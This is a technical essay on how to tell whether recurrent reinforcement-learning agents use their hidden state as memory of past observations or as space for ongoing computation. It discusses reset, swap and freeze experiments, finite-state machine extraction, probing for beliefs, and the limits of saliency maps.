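Park and colleagues also replaced MemJev's state before each decision with the state from the corresponding point in another episode of the same task. In another test, they froze the state once the robot began to act, so that it contained only the demonstration shown beforehand. The table compares these tests with the reset and with the model trained without memory. The counting tasks depend on how many times the robot has repeated a motion, permanence tasks on where hidden objects are, reference tasks on which object or place a past event involved, and imitation tasks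 on a demonstrated pattern or movement.

| Success rate (%) | Average | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| Trained without memory | 38.2 | 41.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 |
| State rebuilt from eight frames | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| State swapped | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
| State frozen after demonstration | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |

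On reference tasks, a state swapped in from another episode was hardly better than one rebuilt from eight frames. That makes sense if the state records which object mattered in a particular episode. On counting tasks, the swapped state was much better than the rebuilt one, probably because episodes at the same stage often have similar counts.

Freezing the state produced the opposite pattern. It nearly eliminated success at counting, which depends on what the robot has just done, but had little effect on imitation, where the important information comes from the demonstration. Together, the tests are good evidence that MemJev stores history, and they indicate when that history was stored.

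The swapped episodes showed different scenes, however, so the new state could contradict the objects and positions in the current frames, and some of the loss may come from that conflict. It would help to know whether the robot chose the object that was correct in the other episode more often than chance. If so, the transferred state was directing the robot's choice and not merely disrupting it.

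### Erasing the state, then giving the network time

The most direct way to separate stored history from a carried-over result is to erase the state and see whether the current frame alone can restore the agent's performance. The experimenter pauses the game, resets the state and shows the agent the current frame k times without carrying out its actions. Then the game continues normally.

If the replacement state contains nothing about the current episode, then after k repetitions of the observation o, all the new state's information about the episode must come from o. The uncertainty about the best action therefore can't fall below H(A\* | o).

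In the maze, this minimum is one bit, so the agent will choose correctly half the time, whether after one repetition or a thousand. In Sokoban, the minimum is zero, apart from the small effect of the hidden clock, so the network can recover completely if its ticks can rebuild the plan.

Since thinking steps can affect an agent whose state is intact, the experiment needs four conditions: with and without the reset, and with and without the repetitions. One way to measure recovery is

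recovery(k) = (reset with k repetitions − reset with none) / (intact with k repetitions − reset with none)

where each term is a success rate. Suppose a Sokoban agent solves 84% of levels with its state intact and ten thinking steps, 40% after a reset, and 78% after a reset followed by ten thinking steps. (These numbers are invented.) Its recovery is 38/44, or about 86%. For a maze agent that normally always succeeds, the three rates would be 100%, 50% and 50%, and its recovery would be 0.

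The repetitions have to come before the agent acts again, because a Sokoban agent that has lost its plan may make an irreversible mistake before it can rebuild the plan.

The DRC will probably recover after its state is set to zeros. Apart from the clock, any board reached halfway through a level is itself a legal level, so after the reset the agent is in almost the same position as one starting a new, partly solved level. In ordinary levels, the plan improves over the first 15 ticks. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) also found that when they imposed a poor plan on the DRC and then stopped interfering, it usually replaced the plan.

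Recovery may be incomplete, though, because training levels may rarely begin with a partly solved board. Extra thinking steps also make the DRC fail some levels it would otherwise solve.

Park and colleagues' reset resembles the history side of this test, but it rebuilds the state from eight recent frames instead of repeating one. With its normal state, MemJev chose the right subgoal in at least 94% of decisions during the first 6.4 seconds after a demonstration, when the end of the demonstration was still within the eight-frame window. After 51 to 65 seconds, it was right 70.6% of the time with its normal state but only 30.6% with the rebuilt one. Eight updates on recent frames did not replace what the state had kept from the demonstration. The model was always trained with a longer history, so some of this difference may again come from the mismatch.

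### How the results could mislead

An agent can fail to recover even if its state held only a plan. The replacement may put the network in a state it can't leave, as when the state of the tanh network stays at 0. Or the computation may need information to spread further than the network can carry it, as when paths fade on large Sokoban boards. So experimenters should try several replacement states and several values of k. They should also check that the agent can solve the same board when a new level starts from that position.

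An agent can also succeed after a reset on a task that requires memory if some of the history is still available elsewhere. A state rebuilt from the last eight frames will contain the colour of the light if the corridor is only six steps long. The agent's own actions may also preserve the information. In a maze with a wide corridor, it could walk along the left wall after a red light and the right wall after a green one. Its position at the fork would then show which colour it had seen. By the definition used here, the current observation would contain the information, so the agent could turn the correct way with a blank state.

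A recurrent state may hold nothing useful but still have to be in its normal range for the network to work. This case is the hardest to distinguish from a carried-over result, such as a plan, because in both cases the agent does worse after a reset and recovers after several repetitions. The recovery time may distinguish them. A plan should take longer to rebuild for a longer corridor or a more complicated board, while a return to the normal range should take about as long on easy boards as on hard ones.

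The table shows what we would expect from each agent, assuming that the experimenter has controlled for the side effects of repetition.

| Experiment | Maze agent that stored the colour | Sokoban agent with a plan | Agent that only needs a normal range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset, then act at once | Right half the time | Worse, mainly on difficult levels | Worse |
| Same picture repeated, state intact | No change | Better if the plan is unfinished | No change |
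| States swapped between histories with the same picture | Turns the wrong way if the colours differ | May change route, but about as successful | No change |
| Reset, then same picture repeated | Still right half the time | Recovers, more slowly on difficult levels | Recovers, at a similar speed on all levels |

The robots that Dai and colleagues trained with domain randomisation would suit these tests. In a simulator, a researcher can easily stop the arm, replace the LSTM's state with its average and show one camera image repeatedly. If the robots' success rate then returned to normal, a single image would be enough, and the robots would have been using their state for extra computation or merely needed it in its normal range. If the success rate stayed low even with many repetitions and several replacement states, the robots were probably combining information from different images.

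## What if one recurrent state does both jobs?

If a Sokoban agent could see only the squares within two steps of it, it would have to remember the walls and boxes it had passed and plan routes through squares it couldn't currently see. The recurrent state would have to carry both the remembered map and the unfinished plan to the next time step, because the network would have no other way to pass information on.

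We should expect recurrent state to serve both memory and computation whenever a task hides information and also requires planning. Even an agent with a perfect belief state may need many ticks to choose a good action, just as a Sokoban agent does when it can see the whole board.

The two uses can also merge. Suppose the agent saw a key earlier, worked out how to get back to it, and now carries only the instruction "left, then left again". The current picture doesn't show the key's location, so the agent couldn't recompute the route. By Shannon's criterion the route is stored history, even though it took computation to produce. In a fully observed task, the same route would be a carried-over result.

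In principle, we can measure the two contributions separately. I(s; A\* | o) measures how much information from the history the state carries about the best action, beyond what the current observation o provides. To measure how much computation the state saves, we can condition on the full history h of observations and actions instead, using I_𝒱(s → A\* | h). The history determines A\*, so the state can't add Shannon information about it, but it can help a predictor with limited computation. Some of that help may come from not having to find the relevant frame in a long history, so even this measure doesn't isolate planning.

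### Why erasing the whole state can't divide the credit

Suppose an agent sees a red or green light for one frame. Later it sees two tangled corridors, one leading to an exit and the other to food. It should take the exit if the light was red and the food if it was green. It has to remember the colour and take several steps to trace the corridors. All four combinations of light colour and exit corridor are equally likely.

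If we erase only the colour, only the traced route, or both just before the agent chooses, it is right half the time. Each of these erasures lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points, so the two separate losses add up to twice the joint loss. The agent needs both pieces, and there is no correct way to divide the 50 points between them.

If we erase the state and then repeat the picture, the agent can trace the corridors again, but it still doesn't know the colour, so it stays at 50%. The experiment would detect the stored history and miss the computation. To detect both, we have to change one part of the state and leave the other alone, which requires knowing where each is.

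### How the Sokoban network keeps a move for later

In the Sokoban network, researchers have located some of the contents of the recurrent state. Two boxes may have to cross the same square, for example one going right and then another going down. The short-term path channels for these directions suppress each other, so they can't hold both moves at that square. Taufeeque and colleagues (2025) label seven of the 20 box-direction channels as long-term. These can hold "down" while a short-term channel holds "right".

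Short-term channels cover roughly the next 10 steps and long-term ones roughly steps 10 to 50. Together they distinguish squares where a box will make a given move from squares where it won't, with an AUC above 95% up to 50 steps ahead. (AUC is the chance of ranking a random square of the first kind above one of the second.)

The long-term "down" channel passes its move to a short-term "down" channel, mainly through that channel's input gate. Until the box is pushed right, the short-term "right" channel keeps this gate almost shut. The long-term channel already signals the output gate, but the cell contains almost nothing to output. Once the box has moved right, the network removes "right" from the plan at that square. The input gate can then open, and "down" becomes the next move there.

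In a made-up example, the cell starts empty, and the candidate value and output gate are both 0.9. If the input gate is 0.02, the cell becomes 0.018 and the channel outputs about 0.02. If the input gate is 0.9 instead, the cell becomes 0.81 and the channel outputs about 0.60.

The instruction the network holds is a carried-over result, because the board contains everything needed to work out both moves and their order. It still looks a lot like ordinary memory, since the network holds the instruction until some event and then acts on it.

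The network also makes little use of the part of the LSTM designed to keep information unchanged. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the forget gates with their average values, performance fell by only 2.7%. Replacing the cell state with its average at the first tick of every step lowered performance by 21.3%. When they did the same to the output h, the network solved no levels. Averages can be unnatural values, so this failure doesn't measure how much information h carries. They conclude that most information from earlier ticks travels through h and the convolutions that process it. The plan therefore seems to last mainly because the network keeps rewriting it, so storing it is itself a computation.

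### Turning a recurrent policy into a finite machine

Another approach is to replace the continuous recurrent state with a small number of distinct states and draw the transitions between them. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, convert a trained policy into a Moore machine, a finite-state machine in which each state has a fixed action attached. The method has six steps:

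1. Run the trained policy and record its recurrent states and the features it extracts from each observation.
2. Train two autoencoders, one for the states and one for the features. An autoencoder compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input. Here each unit of the code can only be −1, 0 or 1, which is why Koul and colleagues call the autoencoder a quantised bottleneck. Rounding has no useful gradient, so training passes the gradient through as if the rounding weren't there.
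3. Insert the autoencoders into the policy, so that every recurrent state and every set of features has to pass through its code.
4. If the policy now plays worse, train it further to match the original network's action probabilities.
5. Run it again and list which state code follows each combination of state code and observation code.
6. Merge states that behave identically, and merge observations that have identical effects.

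If each observation in the resulting machine always leads to the same next state, regardless of the current state, the policy doesn't need memory. If only one kind of observation is left, the policy doesn't use its observations.

Koul and colleagues first tried the method on small tasks where they knew the right answer. The agent had to name which of four modes the environment was in.

| Task | What the best policy uses | States | Observations |
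|---|---|---|---|
| Amnesia | Current observation only | 4 | 4 |
| Blind | Memory only | 10 | 1 |
| Tracker | Both | 10 | 4 |

With four code sizes for each task, the method recovered the known minimal machine in 11 of 12 cases.

They then applied it to Atari agents. For Pong, the smallest machine had 3 memory states and 10 observations, and got the perfect score of 21. Each action had one state, and each observation determined the next state regardless of the current one, so the machine needed no memory. For Bowling, the machine had between 24 and 33 states and a single observation. It played a fixed opening sequence, then repeated a loop of actions, and scored the same as the original network. In Freeway, the machine went up on every step.

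The method can lose rare but important behaviour. In Breakout, the original network scored 773, but the best machine scored 423 because it never learned to press the button that continues the game after the first board is cleared.

### Two opposite accounts of Pong

Danesh, Koul and colleagues (2021), in *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, found that the final merging step can combine moments that look completely different to a person. They kept the full machine and simplified only the drawing, for example by replacing a long unbranched sequence with one arrow. The states left in the drawing are mostly decision points, where the next state depends on the observation.

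In one Pong machine with 384 states, the main decision point came once per round and led into one of three loops. The choice depended on a tiny difference in the ball's starting position between odd and even rounds. Danesh and colleagues removed branches one at a time, keeping each removal if performance held up. Removing every branch left a fixed sequence of actions that still scored 21. The same was true of all seven Atari games they tested.

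They compare such choices to a driver's choice between two equally good routes based on whether the temperature is an odd or even number. The temperature affects which route the driver takes, but not how well the trip goes.

The 2018 analysis describes a Pong policy that needs only observations, with no memory. The 2021 analysis describes one that needs only to track its place in a sequence. The networks were different, but the 2021 paper also produced small merged machines for its own Pong network. Both analyses can be right about what is sufficient because these games were deterministic, so a policy can identify the moment from either the current frame or the number of steps taken.

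The merging step may also favour the memoryless description. The Pong machines had around 380 states and 370 observations before merging, which allows about 140,000 combinations, and a deterministic game probably visits only a few hundred of them. If two states never received the same observation, there is no recorded evidence that they respond to it differently, so the method can merge them. A machine without memory can therefore reproduce the recorded play even if the original network relied on its recurrent state. Testing whether the network did rely on it would require changing that state during play.

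Randomness makes the roles of observation and memory easier to separate, but it also makes the machines harder to simplify. In Lunar Lander, where the starting conditions vary, pruning removed only 11 of the 195 decision points in one machine. In randomised versions of the Atari games, different episodes mostly went through different states, and Danesh and colleagues could not produce a readable machine.

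### What a finite machine misses

A Moore machine moves from one state to the next in a single step, however much computation the original network did. If a network runs twelve ticks on one picture to produce an answer, the machine contains only a direct link from picture to action and leaves out the extra computation.

If the network spreads the same work over several steps, that work looks like memory in the machine. In the twelve-cell path example, an agent with three ticks per step waits three times and enters on the fourth step if there is an exit at the end. The machine would have a chain of waiting states followed by an entering state. An agent that counted to four before entering would produce the same machine, although it had no computation to finish.

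Extra runs that repeat the same picture could help distinguish remembering from computing. Two agents in the red-and-green maze would remain in separate states however often they saw the same fork. But two agents tracing the same path from different starting states should eventually reach the same state, because the picture determines the answer. Whether the states merge when the picture is repeated is therefore more informative than how many states there are.

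Plans are also hard to represent with a short list of states. Each Boxoban level needs its own plan, so an extracted machine might contain a separate set of states for every level. It could reproduce the moves without capturing the general rule that extends a path by one square at a time.

### Memory and planning in a foraging agent

The foraging task ForageWorld clearly requires memory and could reward planning. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025) place an agent in a 96×96 arena where it sees only a 9×11 window, about 1% of the area. The agent has to eat, drink, sleep and avoid predators. Food patches run out and refill slowly, so it does best if it remembers several and moves between them. Every episode uses a new arena.

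The agent's recurrent state is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a simpler relative of the LSTM, with 512 numbers. In the main version, training also required the agent to report its position relative to where it started. After exploring in widening loops, trained agents returned directly to patches they had found earlier. An analysis of 7,978 choices between patches found that they preferred patches they had visited recently and patches where they had seen more food. (Recently visited patches are probably also closer, and the analysis had no separate variable for distance.)

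Linear probes on the recurrent state could predict the agent's position better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future. Many of the same units contributed to both predictions, though the overlap shrank at longer time ranges, and it shrank more in networks with 90% of their weights removed. This is some evidence that information about the past and the future is partly separate.

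It is weaker evidence that one part is memory and the other a plan. Training required the network to report the agent's present position, and the past and future positions are usually near it. Agents also tended to return to their starting point, so a probe could predict the future position better by shifting its estimate slightly towards the start. A better test would give the probe the agent's current position, view and recent movement, and check whether adding the recurrent state improves the prediction.

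When Simmons-Edler and colleagues removed the position-reporting objective, probes for both the past and the future fell to chance accuracy. The agents performed worse in large arenas but not small ones, and their movement patterns hardly changed. If the probes had been decoding the plan that guided the agents, we might expect their movements to change more. But the agents could have kept a plan in a form that linear probes can't decode.

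In a 2026 article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan conclude that ForageWorld requires memory, and that planning helps but isn't necessary. The claim about memory is convincing, because agents head straight for patches far outside their view. The article also cites the poor performance of agents without recurrence, but removing recurrence takes away extra computation as well as stored history, so this result can't show which loss caused the poor performance.

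They acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether an agent is planning a route or deciding from moment to moment using what it remembers. Their evidence for planning is that the agent's future position can be decoded from its recurrent state. This evidence would be much stronger if editing that position in the state changed where the agent went, as similar edits do in Sokoban.

### Separating the uses by design

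Experimenters can train agents that lack one of the two uses of recurrent state, instead of trying to separate the contents of one trained state. The simplest design has four agents, one for each combination of carried or no carried state and few or many ticks per step.

If state is not carried between steps, no history can get through, so the difference between running many ticks and running few estimates the value of extra computation within a step. With few ticks, the difference between carrying state and not carrying it combines the effects of stored history and of computation spread over several steps. With many ticks, that difference comes closer to the value of stored history alone, provided the network can finish its computation within a step.

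The interaction is the benefit of carried state with many ticks minus its benefit with few. It is negative if the two features can replace each other and positive if the agent needs both. The table shows the percentage of correct choices in the example with the light and the tangled corridors, assuming that tracing the corridors takes 12 ticks and that every agent learns the best policy available to it.

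| What the agent needs | No carry, 3 ticks | No carry, 12 ticks | Carry, 3 ticks | Carry, 12 ticks | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Route, may wait | 50 | 100 | 100 | 100 | −50 |
| Route, must choose at once | 50 | 100 | 50 | 100 | 0 |
| Colour and route, may wait | 50 | 50 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Colour and route, must choose at once | 50 | 50 | 50 | 100 | +50 |

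The first and fourth rows are identical. If the agent may wait, carried state lets it both remember the colour and take the time to trace the corridors, so the mixed task looks like a pure test of memory. Experimenters can tell the two tasks apart by also requiring an immediate choice, or by leaving the light on so that nothing is hidden.

Sokoban shows the negative interaction. In the smaller networks that Anokhin and colleagues trained, carried state added 82.8 points with one layer but only 5.8 with sixteen, an interaction of −77 points. (They varied layers instead of ticks.)

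As with resets, switching off a feature after training could overstate its value, so experimenters have to train the four agents separately. Success rates also can't exceed 100%, so if one feature already brings an agent to 98%, the other can't add much, and the interaction will look negative even if the two features help in unrelated ways.

A frozen recurrent network is an intermediate condition. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) reports that agents whose recurrent network kept its random initial weights while the rest of the agent learned did about as well as fully trained agents on most partially observed tasks, and modestly worse on a few. Like the randomised recurrent layers in the robot-arm experiments, these networks can blend recent observations but are unlikely to plan. If a trained recurrent network does much better than a frozen one, it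 has learned either to store the right information or to compute with it. Better storage of history would be unlikely to explain the difference in a fully observed task like Sokoban.

### Giving each job its own place

Some architectures keep intermediate results outside the recurrent state. In *Thinker* (Chung, Anokhin and Krueger, 2023), the agent usually takes 19 imagined steps in a learned model of the environment before each real step. After each imagined step, it receives a summary that includes how often it has tried each action and the average and best returns it found. Chung and colleagues point out that, because this summary holds the intermediate results, the agent can carry out common planning methods, such as tree search, without any memory of its own.

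In Sokoban, after 50 million frames, the same learning algorithm solved 94.5% of levels with these imagined steps and 56.7% without them. Experimenters can watch the plans directly or erase the summary without changing the agent's own state. But the separation isn't guaranteed, because a recurrent agent can still keep part of its plan in its recurrent state.

Work on looped transformers in 2026 also tries to separate memory from computation, but "memory" can mean different things. In *RecurTrace* (2026), each loop can read the states from a window of three loops at the same position in the text, so the memory is a record of the computation so far. Ordinary looping passes on that record only through its latest state. *MiLoop* (2026) builds solutions to optimisation problems piece by piece and selectively passes computed representations from one step to the next, so its memory is much like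 a carried-over result.

In other models, memory means knowledge learned in training. According to *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026), earlier work found that transformers can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, and that looping doesn't increase this. In *Adaptive Loops and Memory in Transformers* (2026), Frey, Shomali and colleagues therefore added memory banks, tables of learned vectors that the model can look up. The tables don't change after training, so they can't record anything about the current text and aren't stored history in the sense used for agents.

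Frey and colleagues trained small 12-layer language models in which each layer could run up to three times. The table compares them on commonsense questions and on mathematics, where the score is the number of bits needed to predict each byte of text. The memory banks are the best of three versions.

| Model | Commonsense accuracy (higher is better) | Mathematics, bits per byte (lower is better) |
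|---|---|---|
| 12 layers, no loops | 47.7% | 2.163 |
| 12 layers, looped | 50.1% | 1.687 |
| 12 layers, looped, with memory banks | 51.1% | 1.616 |
| 36 different layers | 52.3% | 1.801 |

Loops helped most with mathematics, where the looped model beat one with three times as many layers. Frey and colleagues interpret this as evidence that loops improve computation, while knowledge needs more parameters. The results only partly support that interpretation, because the memory banks also improved mathematics, and in the other two versions they lowered commonsense accuracy below that of the looped model without them. The experiment also had no model with memory banks but without loops, which is needed to measure how the two interact.

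## What goes wrong when the state is read as a belief, or the current frame as the cause?

A recurrent state is a list of numbers, so researchers interpret it using assumptions about what it is for. In an agent like the Sokoban network, the state holds a plan. Researchers who assume it holds the agent's beliefs about parts of the world it can't see will mistake that plan for knowledge about the world. If they instead treat the state as background and explain each action by the current frame, they will overlook the plan. Both assumptions are common, and each is right for some agents.

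### Where recurrent state does encode a belief

In a partially observed task, a belief state contains everything from the past that an agent needs, so training for reward should lead recurrent networks to learn something like it. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst, 2022) tested this by estimating the mutual information between an agent's recurrent state and the correct belief throughout training.

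One of their tasks was a maze like the one with the red or green light, where only the first observation shows which way to turn at the end of a corridor. The maze had 51 positions and two layouts, which makes 102 possible situations, so a network that kept the whole belief would hold log₂ 102, or about 6.67 bits. The best networks held about 6.5 bits. Across five recurrent architectures, networks with more information about the belief earned more reward (a correlation of 0.82), and none with less than 5 bits earned the maximum. The relationship also held, though less strongly, when the agent sometimes moved at random, and on a simulated mountain where it observed only its approximate altitude.

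Turning the right way takes only one of those bits. Most of the others concern the agent's position, which matters because these agents learned to predict future reward. With a discount factor of 0.98, the treasure is worth 4 at the junction but about 1.5 at the start of the corridor. The total therefore doesn't show which part of the belief a network has. A network that only counted its steps would hold log₂ 51, or about 5.67 bits, and would still have to guess which way to turn at the junction.

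Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, compared LSTMs more closely with ideal Bayesian agents. They trained the LSTMs on ten prediction tasks and four bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses between two slot machines with unknown payouts. If each machine either pays or doesn't, an ideal Bayesian agent only has to count the wins and losses on each. The trained LSTMs behaved almost exactly like the ideal agents. A small network could also translate an LSTM's state into the ideal agent's statistics, and the translated state led to nearly the same predictions and choices.

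Translation in the other direction worked less well, probably because the LSTMs kept details they didn't need. For a coin with an unknown bias, heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads lead to the same correct belief, but they may leave an LSTM in two different states. So even when an LSTM's state can be read as a belief, two different states can represent the same belief.

Theory gives a further reason for caution. Zhao and colleagues extended their result on linear memory to worlds that follow a fixed rule except for rare random changes, which happen with a probability proportional to a small number ε. They constructed a linear memory that picks the wrong state at a rate proportional to ε log(1/ε), which vanishes as ε shrinks and matches the best achievable rate. When there are two states that normally stay the same, the memory updates the log odds w between them like this:

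w′ = (1 − δ)w + δL

Here L is the log odds from the newest reading alone, and δ sets how fast the memory adapts. Suppose a sensor is right 80% of the time, so each reading gives odds of 4 to 1. If the memory starts at even odds, its odds never exceed 4 to 1, however many readings agree. But if the world switches state on only 1% of steps, the correct belief after a long run of agreeing readings is about 99.7%, or roughly 300 to 1. The memory can still show which state is more likely, but a researcher who read its numbers as probabilities would greatly underestimate the strength of the evidence.

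Training doesn't always produce a belief-like state, even when the task calls for one. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) trained agents on small hidden machines that change state with each symbol in a sequence. The agent sees every symbol, chooses about half of them, and earns a reward only if the machine ends in an accepting state. In one task, it has to make the total number of 1s even. A GRU tracked the machine's state perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct answers. When the same kind of network was trained on reward with a weak reinforcement learning method, probes for that state did no better than chance, and the agent earned about as much as random play.

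Allchin then used a stronger method to test 103 machines in which no symbol sends two states to the same next state. The trained agents failed the state probe on 86 of them. Most of those agents earned little reward, but a few earned a lot even though the probe could not decode the machine's state. High reward therefore makes a belief-like state more likely but does not guarantee one.

Reading the state as a belief is a reasonable starting point for many recurrent Atari agents. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) argues that Atari games should count as partially observable, partly because performance changes so much with the number of frames an agent receives at once. If so, a recurrent agent's estimate of a ball's speed is a belief in the ordinary sense.

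### A belief about a board in plain view

In a fully observed task, the correct belief puts probability 1 on the state shown in the picture. If the Sokoban network has two different recurrent states on the same board, they can't represent two different correct beliefs about the puzzle. The hidden step count is a small exception. The states might differ in the plan or in how far the network has got with it, or the difference might be a harmless leftover from the route the player took.

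The simplified example of two competing routes shows how easy it is to mistake a plan for a belief. The activations for "down" and "right" both start at 1.00, and after four updates they are 1.52 and 0.16. If we divide each by their total, the "probability" of "down" rises from 50% to about 90%, as a belief might with new evidence, even though the agent has received none and the route to the right is as good as it was at the start. The activation for "down" ends higher because its weights reinforce it slightly more. A researcher who took the 90% for a belief might conclude that the agent had discovered a problem with the other route.

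The network can fairly be called uncertain about which move is best, just as a person halfway through a long multiplication doesn't yet know the product, though the question determines it. But a correct belief about a noiseless board shouldn't change when the agent sees the board again, whereas the Sokoban network's plan improves over repeated views. The network needs more computation rather than a better camera. Anyone who calls its state a belief in this sense should specify that the belief is about the solution, not the board.

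*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Rodrigues and Kang, 2026) studies the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM), which solves visible puzzles by repeatedly updating two recurrent states, a fast "low-level" one and a slower "high-level" one. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, setting the high-level state to zero at only the first of the model's 16 steps lowered the share of correct cells by 6.8 percentage points, while doing so at only the last step lowered it by 26.0. We would expect this pattern if the state holds a draft solution, because after an early erasure the model has more steps to rebuild the draft from the puzzle.

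They also replaced the high-level state with one from a different puzzle. The answer shifted towards the other puzzle, and even some of the digits given in the original were overwritten. A simpler explanation than belief is that the model builds its answer partly from a stored draft, and that a draft from another puzzle can override the input. If the state were a belief, the model would be wrong about digits it receives as input.

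### Information that an agent holds but doesn't use

Decoding a past event from the recurrent state shows only in a weak sense that the agent remembers it, because a recurrent network mixes every input into its state, and a large network can preserve a lot of the past by accident. In the bandit tasks, Mikulik and colleagues could often translate an LSTM's state into the ideal statistics about as accurately before training as after it. They suspect that a large untrained network sends almost every history to a different state, so a flexible decoder can recover the statistics. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* similarly found that recurrent networks with frozen random weights could support recall over hundreds of steps. An untrained network is therefore an important control for any probe of the past.

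The number of bits that can be decoded about a variable from the state is a poor measure of that variable's importance, because training doesn't remove all useless information. Lambrechts and colleagues added variables to their maze that drifted at random and had no effect on reward. As a GRU agent learned, its state lost information about these variables and gained information about the relevant ones. But with four irrelevant variables, the state still held more information about them than about the relevant ones, because there was much more to record about them.

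A probe may also infer the past from the present. In Sokoban, the player's current position limits its previous position to a few squares, so decoding the previous position is evidence that the state stores it only if the probe is more accurate than a similar probe given only the current board.

The recurrent state can hold a genuine record of a past event that has no effect on the agent's choices. Suppose the policy scores an action as w·s, the dot product of a weight vector w and the recurrent state s. If the event is recorded along a direction p, changing the record by ε changes the score by ε(w·p), which is zero when w and p are perpendicular, however accurately a probe can read the event. But later updates might move the record into a direction that the policy uses, so an experimenter has to edit the record and then follow the agent until the event would matter.

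Language researchers faced this problem earlier. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues introduced amnesic probing, which removes the information a probe reads and measures how the model's behavior changes. According to *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026), they found that a probe's accuracy need not correlate with how much the information matters to the task. *Before the Choice* (2026) cites a related 2021 result by Ravichander and colleagues, who found that probes could accurately read properties a model didn't need.

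Rodrigues and Kang ran this kind of test on HRM. By the last step, linear probes could detect properties such as broken Sudoku rules and valid maze paths with about 90% accuracy. But removing the directions the probes used did no more harm than removing random directions.

The information may still be useful despite that result, because the model may keep other copies of it or store it in a form that survives removing one direction. Rodrigues and Kang also looked for important features with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations into many features that are rarely active. Removing these features had larger effects, but removing the 50 top-ranked ones did no more damage than removing 50 random ones. Since erasing the whole state clearly did harm, they conclude that the information the model uses is spread widely across the state.

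A probe's success at reading information from part of a network may not show whether that part affects the answer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. In the middle layers, replacing the parts of the network that represented the objects changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. In the final layer, probes could read the count from those parts, but replacing them no longer affected the answer.

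Wrong claims about what an agent knows have practical consequences. Someone might conclude from a probe that a robot remembers which door it came through, and rely on the robot to find its way out. They should first change the door recorded in its state and check that the robot heads for a different one.

### What a saliency map measures

A saliency map shades the parts of a picture that most affect a network's output. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made such maps for Atari agents with an LSTM. They blurred one small region of the current frame at a time and measured how much the agent's action scores changed:

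S(t, i, j) = ½ |π(I₁, …, Iₜ₋₁, Iₜ) − π(I₁, …, Iₜ₋₁, Iₜ′)|²

Here I₁ to Iₜ are the frames so far, Iₜ′ is the current frame blurred around pixel (i, j), and π is the list of action scores before the network turns them into probabilities. Both terms have the same earlier frames, and so the same carried state. The map therefore measures what a region of the current frame adds to what the agent already carries.

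This affects how we should interpret one of their best-known examples. As the ball approached a strong Pong agent, the map highlighted the agent's own paddle and "not even the ball". Greydanus and colleagues explain that the ball and the opponent move deterministically, so the agent needs to pay little attention to them in any one frame, and they conclude that it had learned a precise series of moves. They may be right, since Danesh and colleagues later showed that a fixed sequence of actions is enough to win at deterministic Pong.

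But the map would look much the same if the agent were tracking the ball. The agent had seen the ball in earlier frames, and the LSTM could have stored its position and speed, so blurring the ball once would remove little new information. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by hiding the ball for its whole approach. The agent should then start to miss if it tracks the ball, but play as before if it is repeating a memorized sequence.

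Greydanus and colleagues acknowledge that their maps leave out memory. In a preliminary test, they shrank the LSTM's cell state by 1% and found that this affected the Pong and Breakout agents most just before the ball reached the paddle. They add that the agents might be sensitive to any disturbance at that moment.

Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, criticize how researchers use saliency maps. They reviewed 11 reinforcement learning papers and collected 46 claims based on these maps. Of these, 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behavior, but only three came with further experimental evidence.

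They then tested several explanations by changing the game itself. Breakout agents are known for digging a tunnel through the bricks, and the tunnel often lights up on the map, which suggests that the agent aims at it. If so, the bright patch should follow when the bricks and the tunnel move sideways. Instead, it grew weaker when they moved left and stronger when they moved right. In Amidar, a maze game, the displayed score lit up. Different changes to the score lowered the agent's reward by different amounts, but the score's brightness followed almost the same course each time, so the map did not show which changes would hurt the agent.

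These agents had no recurrent state, so the criticism applies even when the network has only the current input. Atrey and colleagues note that repeated interventions would work less well on recurrent agents, which can memorize. An altered frame has a lasting effect on the state, so the experimenter has to restore a saved copy of the state before the next test.

Saliency maps can still answsome questions well. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with added hint pixels, which encoded the move an expert agent would make, and others on frames with random pixels in their place. The two groups looked equally competent, but the maps showed which agents relied on the hints. Of 31 students surveyed, 48% thought the hint-reading agent had the more robust strategy when they had seen only videos, and this fell to 26% after they also saw the maps.

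This was a good test of the method, but an easy one for recurrent agents, because the hint concerns the current move and an agent can't carry the answer over from an earlier frame. Success with hints doesn't show that the maps also work for something that has been in view for a while, such as a wall.

### A wall that decided the route ten frames ago

Suppose an agent can reach its goal by a direct path or a detour, and a wall blocks the direct path. On the first frame, the network sees the wall and plans the detour. Let p be the strength of that plan in the recurrent state. It is 1 after the first frame if the wall is visible there, and 0 otherwise. On each later frame, the network updates it by

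p′ = 0.9p + 0.1x

where x is 1 if the new frame shows the wall and 0 if it doesn't. The agent takes the detour with probability 1/(1 + e^(−10(p − 0.5))). At frame 11 it reaches the point where the two paths separate, with the wall still in view.

An experimenter replays the recorded frames and hides the wall in some of them.

| Frames in which the wall is hidden | Plan strength at frame 11 | Probability of the detour |
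|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 99% |
| Frame 11 only | 0.90 | 98% |
| Frame 1 only | 0.65 | 82% |
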